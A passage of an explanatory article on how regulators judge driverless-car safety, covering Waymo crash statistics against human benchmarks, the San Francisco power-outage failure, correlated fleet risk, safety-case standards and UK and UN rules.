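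A child could also step out just 1 meter ahead, and no useful speed is low enough for the car to stop in time. A program that always drove slowly enough for the worst case would hardly move on a street with parked cars. It therefore has to estimate how likely a hidden child is, which depends on the place and the time of day. The geometry can be the same beside a school at half past eight and beside a warehouse at midnight, so the program needs contextual understanding, or a map and a timetable, to distinguish them.

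NHTSA has asked Waymo about this, including how the cars identify school zones, how Waymo determines the speed limit in them, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. Waymo's reply is public, but the answers are redacted.

Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision in its November 2026 report on the new school bus query, but gave no outcome.

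NHTSA has also requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned path, its speed and its predictions for other road users. If the program allowed for a hidden child, its planned speed may have dropped beside the line of cars before the girl came into view.

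## Deciding whether such systems are safe enough to use

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its program allowed for a hidden child in Santa Monica, but regulators still have to decide whether such cars are safe enough to use. They can judge by outcomes, comparing how often the cars crash with how often human drivers do. Or they can judge by competence, asking what a system can do, including in situations it hasn't encountered yet. Waymo's cars do very well on outcomes, but crash figures don't fully measure competence.

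### How often Waymo's cars crash

In the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human crashes in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Human Progress reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

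Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271 million miles, through June 2026. Over that distance, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had 3. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if we treat the human rate as exactly known.

Such comparisons are hard because companies and human drivers report different things. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American insurers fund, read the crash reports that operators of driverless cars filed for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public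 roads, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736. They decided that a reasonable person would have, or might have, for 159.

Sixty-four of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. In the table, a value of 1 means the same rate per mile as human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with people | 95% interval |
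|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

This study has not yet been peer-reviewed, and its judgments are subjective. The reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers set aside as too minor. Estimating Waymo's total from mentions of police involvement instead gives about 83 crashes, a rate still 59% below that of human drivers.

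The last two rows show that 50 million miles can establish little about particular kinds of crash. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to tell whether Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers around bicycles or much more dangerous. Waymo's longer record is more informative. Its cars had 9 cyclist crashes that caused injury, while human drivers would have had about 65.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, and finds results that agree in direction with those from crash rates. But the mix can't show how often a fleet crashes. Companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't compute their crash rates. Waymo's results also may not apply to them, since *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco.

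### Average drivers and careful ones

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, which raises the police figure by about half, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use uncorrected police figures for the whole urban area.

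Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the other. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the 0.67 includes every alleged injury, even if it was not reported to the police. So it is safe to say that the cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but not that they have only a tenth as many.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injuries did.

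Another complaint is that the average driver is a poor standard, as in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the average also includes old cars, so the comparison may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

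Insurance claims suggest that the age of human drivers' cars explains little of Waymo's safety advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

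Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo's cars crashed at 0.32 times the average rate, so these drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as average drivers to do better, and some may well do so.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. When a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop arm out, no child was in the way, so the distance counted as crash-free mileage. Koopman told Infobae that such totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) likewise warned, in its response to a British consultation, that comparing totals may hide important differences.

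### Why deaths are hard to count

People care most about fatal crashes, which are so rare that even a large fleet has trouble producing useful figures. Suppose a fleet's true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently. The probability of seeing none in $N$ miles is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

A rate is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives $\lambda N = \ln 20 \approx 3$. The 95% upper bound on the rate after $N$ miles without a death is therefore about $3/N$. To show that a fleet has fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, its cars have to drive

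$$N = \frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without one. The US rate was 1.13 in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). NHTSA estimated it at 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. At 1.06, the fleet needs about 283 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

These national figures include motorways and country roads, where Waymo had hardly driven. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would on average be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the study's 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none. The absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record for those years is therefore only weak evidence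 about its fatal crash rate.

Waymo's cars have since been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September in Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another driver then ran him over and fled. Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but a comparison that counts deaths involving human drivers regardless of fault has to count these too. Human drivers would have been involved in about six such deaths over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. If Waymo had only these two, the result is encouraging but just short of the usual standard of proof, because human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for deaths separately.

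Minor crashes can help show whether a system is safe because they are much more common than serious ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect fairly large differences in minor crashes. But they are an imperfect substitute for serious crashes, because a program that rarely has minor crashes might still have a fault that could cause a fatal one.

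The software also changes, and Waymo's total mileage combines many versions because dividing it would leave too few miles for each. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so it takes more than a year to drive 250 million miles. The fault behind the school bus recall was introduced in a single release and reached most of the cars within a month. No version stays on the road long enough for deaths alone to show whether it is safe, so people have to judge each new version by other means.

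### Cummings's case for looking at competence

Missy Cummings is an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, according to Physics Today's *Q&A*. She argues that machine learning lacks an ability needed in dangerous situations, however good its average results are.

Her argument depends on the distinction between bottom-up and top-down reasoning. In bottom-up reasoning, a system starts from the sensor data and finds the label or action that usually went with similar data in its training. In top-down reasoning, someone uses general knowledge of the situation to interpret what they see. A driver who glimpses a red corner behind a branch knows that it belongs to a stop sign, because drivers expect a stop sign at that intersection. A network trained on few images of signs that are mostly hidden may not detect it.

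Her slides, Cummings (2024), arrange human abilities by how much uncertainty they can deal with:

- Skill keeps a car in its lane, a task that hardly changes from one moment to the next.
- Rules tell a driver what to do in familiar situations, such as at a red light.
- Knowledge lets someone work out what to do when no rule quite fits.
- Expertise is judgment in the most uncertain cases, which people acquire through long experience.

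Learning from examples works well for skills but less well as uncertainty grows, because the training data contain fewer similar cases. Attaching probabilities to a system's guesses doesn't help, because the probabilities come from the same data. One network meant to detect pneumonia had learned to recognize hospitals instead, and it was presumably no less confident at a hospital it had never seen. Cummings concludes that such systems should operate only where uncertainty is low, and that people should remain responsible for the rest.

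*What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by London Reconnections, says that the AI in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT, guessing the next steering input as a chatbot guesses the next word. This comparison fits some driving models better than others. Robotaxis also have detailed maps and hand-written rules, and Waymo now adds a vision-language model for rare scenes.

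The best reply is that people crash mainly because they are drunk, tired, distracted or speeding, not because they lack top-down reasoning. A car that is never any of these can be safer than a person while understanding much less. Quick reactions can also make up for missing foresight. Waymo adds that its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and that its crash rates would be much higher if the cars couldn't handle the situations people handle.

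The IIHS figures support this reply on one point that Cummings raises. Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, lists crashes in which a self-driving car is struck from behind alongside perception problems, presumably because a car that brakes for something that isn't there is more likely to be hit. Being struck from behind was one of the most common types of crash for Waymo's cars, but it probably happened to them less often per mile than to human drivers.

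However, Waymo achieved its record under conditions much like those Cummings recommends. Its cars drove on mapped streets in cities with little snow, stayed off motorways during the IIHS study, and could get help from people. The record is good evidence that a system can be safe within those limits without humanlike understanding, but it can't show what would happen if those limits didn't hold.

### The San Francisco power failure

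Waymo's cars failed for a day in San Francisco when a power outage put out traffic lights across the city on Saturday, December 20, 2025. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' rule was to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as California requires of human drivers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to remote assistance to confirm its decision. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power failures.

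This time the requests came faster than the assistants could answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and usually get six, so nobody waits long. If the rate rises to 15, five more cars join the line every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each waiting car may block an intersection, which causes trouble for other cars and perhaps more requests. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company handles each car separately.

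Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that service resumed on Sunday evening. The company then began giving its cars information about regional power failures so they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

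Cummings could fairly cite this as an example. A driver who has passed three dark traffic lights and a row of dark shops knows that the power is out and expects the next light to be dark too. The cars evidently made too little use of that context, since Waymo had to supply it. The update gives the cars information about the power failure but doesn't enable them to infer its other possible effects, such as people walking in the road because the trains have stopped.

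On the other hand, the program acted as a cautious designer would want when it detected something unusual and requested help. Most of the crossings succeeded, and human drivers were caught in the same gridlock. The failure was in the arrangements for providing help, which were made on the assumption that only a few cars would need it at the same time.

### One program in every car

That assumption is natural for human drivers, whose errors mostly happen independently. One person's lapse at a dark traffic light doesn't make someone across town more likely to have one. Cars in a fleet share a program, and often a map and a group of assistants, so a situation that makes one car fail can make them all fail on the same afternoon.

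Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck on a given day. An average of four cars would then get stuck per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, more than 12 cars would get stuck on the same day only about once in ten years. But if they all have the same cause, all 4,000 cars would stop together on an average of one day in a thousand. A city can tow four cars a day, but 4,000 stopped cars would keep fire engines from getting through.

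Both fleets have the same average, so a rate per mile can't distinguish them. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles can't rule out a bad day either, because they may include only a few citywide emergencies. The number of power failures a fleet has been through matters more for judging that risk than the number of miles it has driven.

Koopman concluded in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can deal with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and interrupt the mobile network that connects the cars to their assistants, all when ambulances most need the streets.

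Human errors aren't completely independent either. Fog and ice affect everyone on a road, and on East Oltorf Street in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. The shared program also has an advantage, since one correction reaches every car. But the update about power failures makes the cars depend on one more shared source of information, and any error or delay in it will affect all of them.

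### Hazards that nobody has listed

Developers can't write a rule for a situation they haven't thought of. They have several ways to limit the damage instead.

One way to reduce the hazards is to restrict where and when the system drives. Its operational design domain is the set of places, roads, weather and times in which it is designed to work. A company can exclude snow or motorways, which removes thousands of hazards without anyone having to list them. But the restriction helps only if the car can detect when it has left the domain. The San Francisco cars were on familiar streets in their usual hours when the conditions changed.

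Remote assistance is meant for situations that the car's program doesn't understand. It works only if the car detects that it needs help, an assistant is free, the connection works and the answer is right. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco didn't detect that it needed help and began to pull over before anyone could advise it. During the power failure, some cars needed help when no assistant was free. In the school bus case, the assistant wrongly answered that the vehicle was not a school bus.

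An international standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. (A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a crashed computer.) Waymo's school bus recall is a good example of what it covers, because every part of the program worked as written. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

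| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Confirm by testing | No action needed until found |
| Hazardous | Change the design or restrict its use | Search for them, then treat them as known |

Developers aim to make both groups of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, acceptably small. They can measure progress on the known ones by testing each one. To find unknown ones, they drive on public roads, vary scenarios at random, and look for combinations that nobody planned.

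Simulation can speed up the search for failures. *TeraSim* (2025) fills a simulated road network with naturally behaving traffic instead of running a fixed list of test cases. It tested the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs. Although the planner had perfect information about its surroundings, it crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A list of standard tests might have missed this. But a simulator can only produce events that its designers or its data allow, so one without power failures can't show how a program handles them.

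Statistics can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Under a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the probability that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is about

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of events so far}}$$

If a company has logged 2,000 odd situations and 40 kinds have occurred only once, about 2% of future odd situations will be of a kind it hasn't logged before. This estimate depends on conditions staying the same, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

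UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman largely wrote, calls for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The company developing the vehicle breaks a general claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or a stated assumption. UL 4600 gives long lists of hazards that the argument has to address but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. It also calls for an independent assessor and requires the company to keep checking its assumptions once the cars are on the road.

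This last requirement helps most with unexpected problems. A safety case for Waymo's cars would probably have to claim that a car that requests help gets a response in time. Stating that claim could prompt an assessor to ask what happens if every car requests help at once. Even if nobody asks, a monitor on waiting times would raise an alarm while only a few cars were waiting. However, a safety case depends on the people who write and review it, and they may all miss the same problem. Waymo has a safety case and says that an independent analysis supports it, but neither prevented the backlog.

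### What the law asks for

Britain has the most demanding wording. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the principles for judging this must aim to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall.

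A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, the benchmark in Waymo's figures. The higher standard comes from the law on human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A court deciding whether someone drove carelessly compares them with a careful and competent driver rather than with what most drivers do.

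The Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* sets out draft principles under five themes: control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation closed in September 2026 and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027. The government expects the full system to be ready late that year, so nobody knows yet how strictly it will apply the test.

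The United Nations adopted a regulation on automated driving in June 2026, and a matching global technical regulation for countries that don't use its approval system. According to UN News (2026), vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft said "competent and careful" and also required freedom from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

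To show this, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring once the cars are in use. The rules rely on these more than on tests with a pass mark, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach suits hazards nobody has listed, since a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of, but it gives the manufacturer's own argument a lot of weight. *ADS IWG*, another document on the site, lists remote assistance among the topics that the first version of the rules doesn't address. Remote assistance was a factor in both the power failure and the January 12 school bus incident.

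S&P Global reports that the United States supported the UN rules but isn't obliged to adopt them. No federal agency has to approve an automated driving system before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but those standards don't cover how well a program drives. The federal government therefore judges these systems mostly by outcomes, usually after they are in use. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States can issue or suspend permits, as California did with Cruise.

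Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody could have calculated Waymo's crash rate if the company hadn't published its mileage. David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

None of these laws requires a system to understand anything. Britain's comes closest because its standard includes anticipating hazards. A car that passes a school at full speed at drop-off time could fall short even if it never hits anyone. But the standard applies to the car's behavior, so a program that slows down because a school is marked on its map would meet it as well as one that predicts children will get out of waiting cars, at least until someone tests both outside a school that isn't on the map.

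The law doesn't require human drivers to be tested for understanding either. A British examiner watches a learner drive for about 40 minutes and doesn't check whether the learner knows that a pedestrian hidden by a van still exists. The test can be that short because the examiner knows what a seventeen-year-old has learned since infancy. If a program drove equally well for 40 minutes, that would be much weaker evidence, and its examiner would also need the safety case, the matched tests and the long monitoring.
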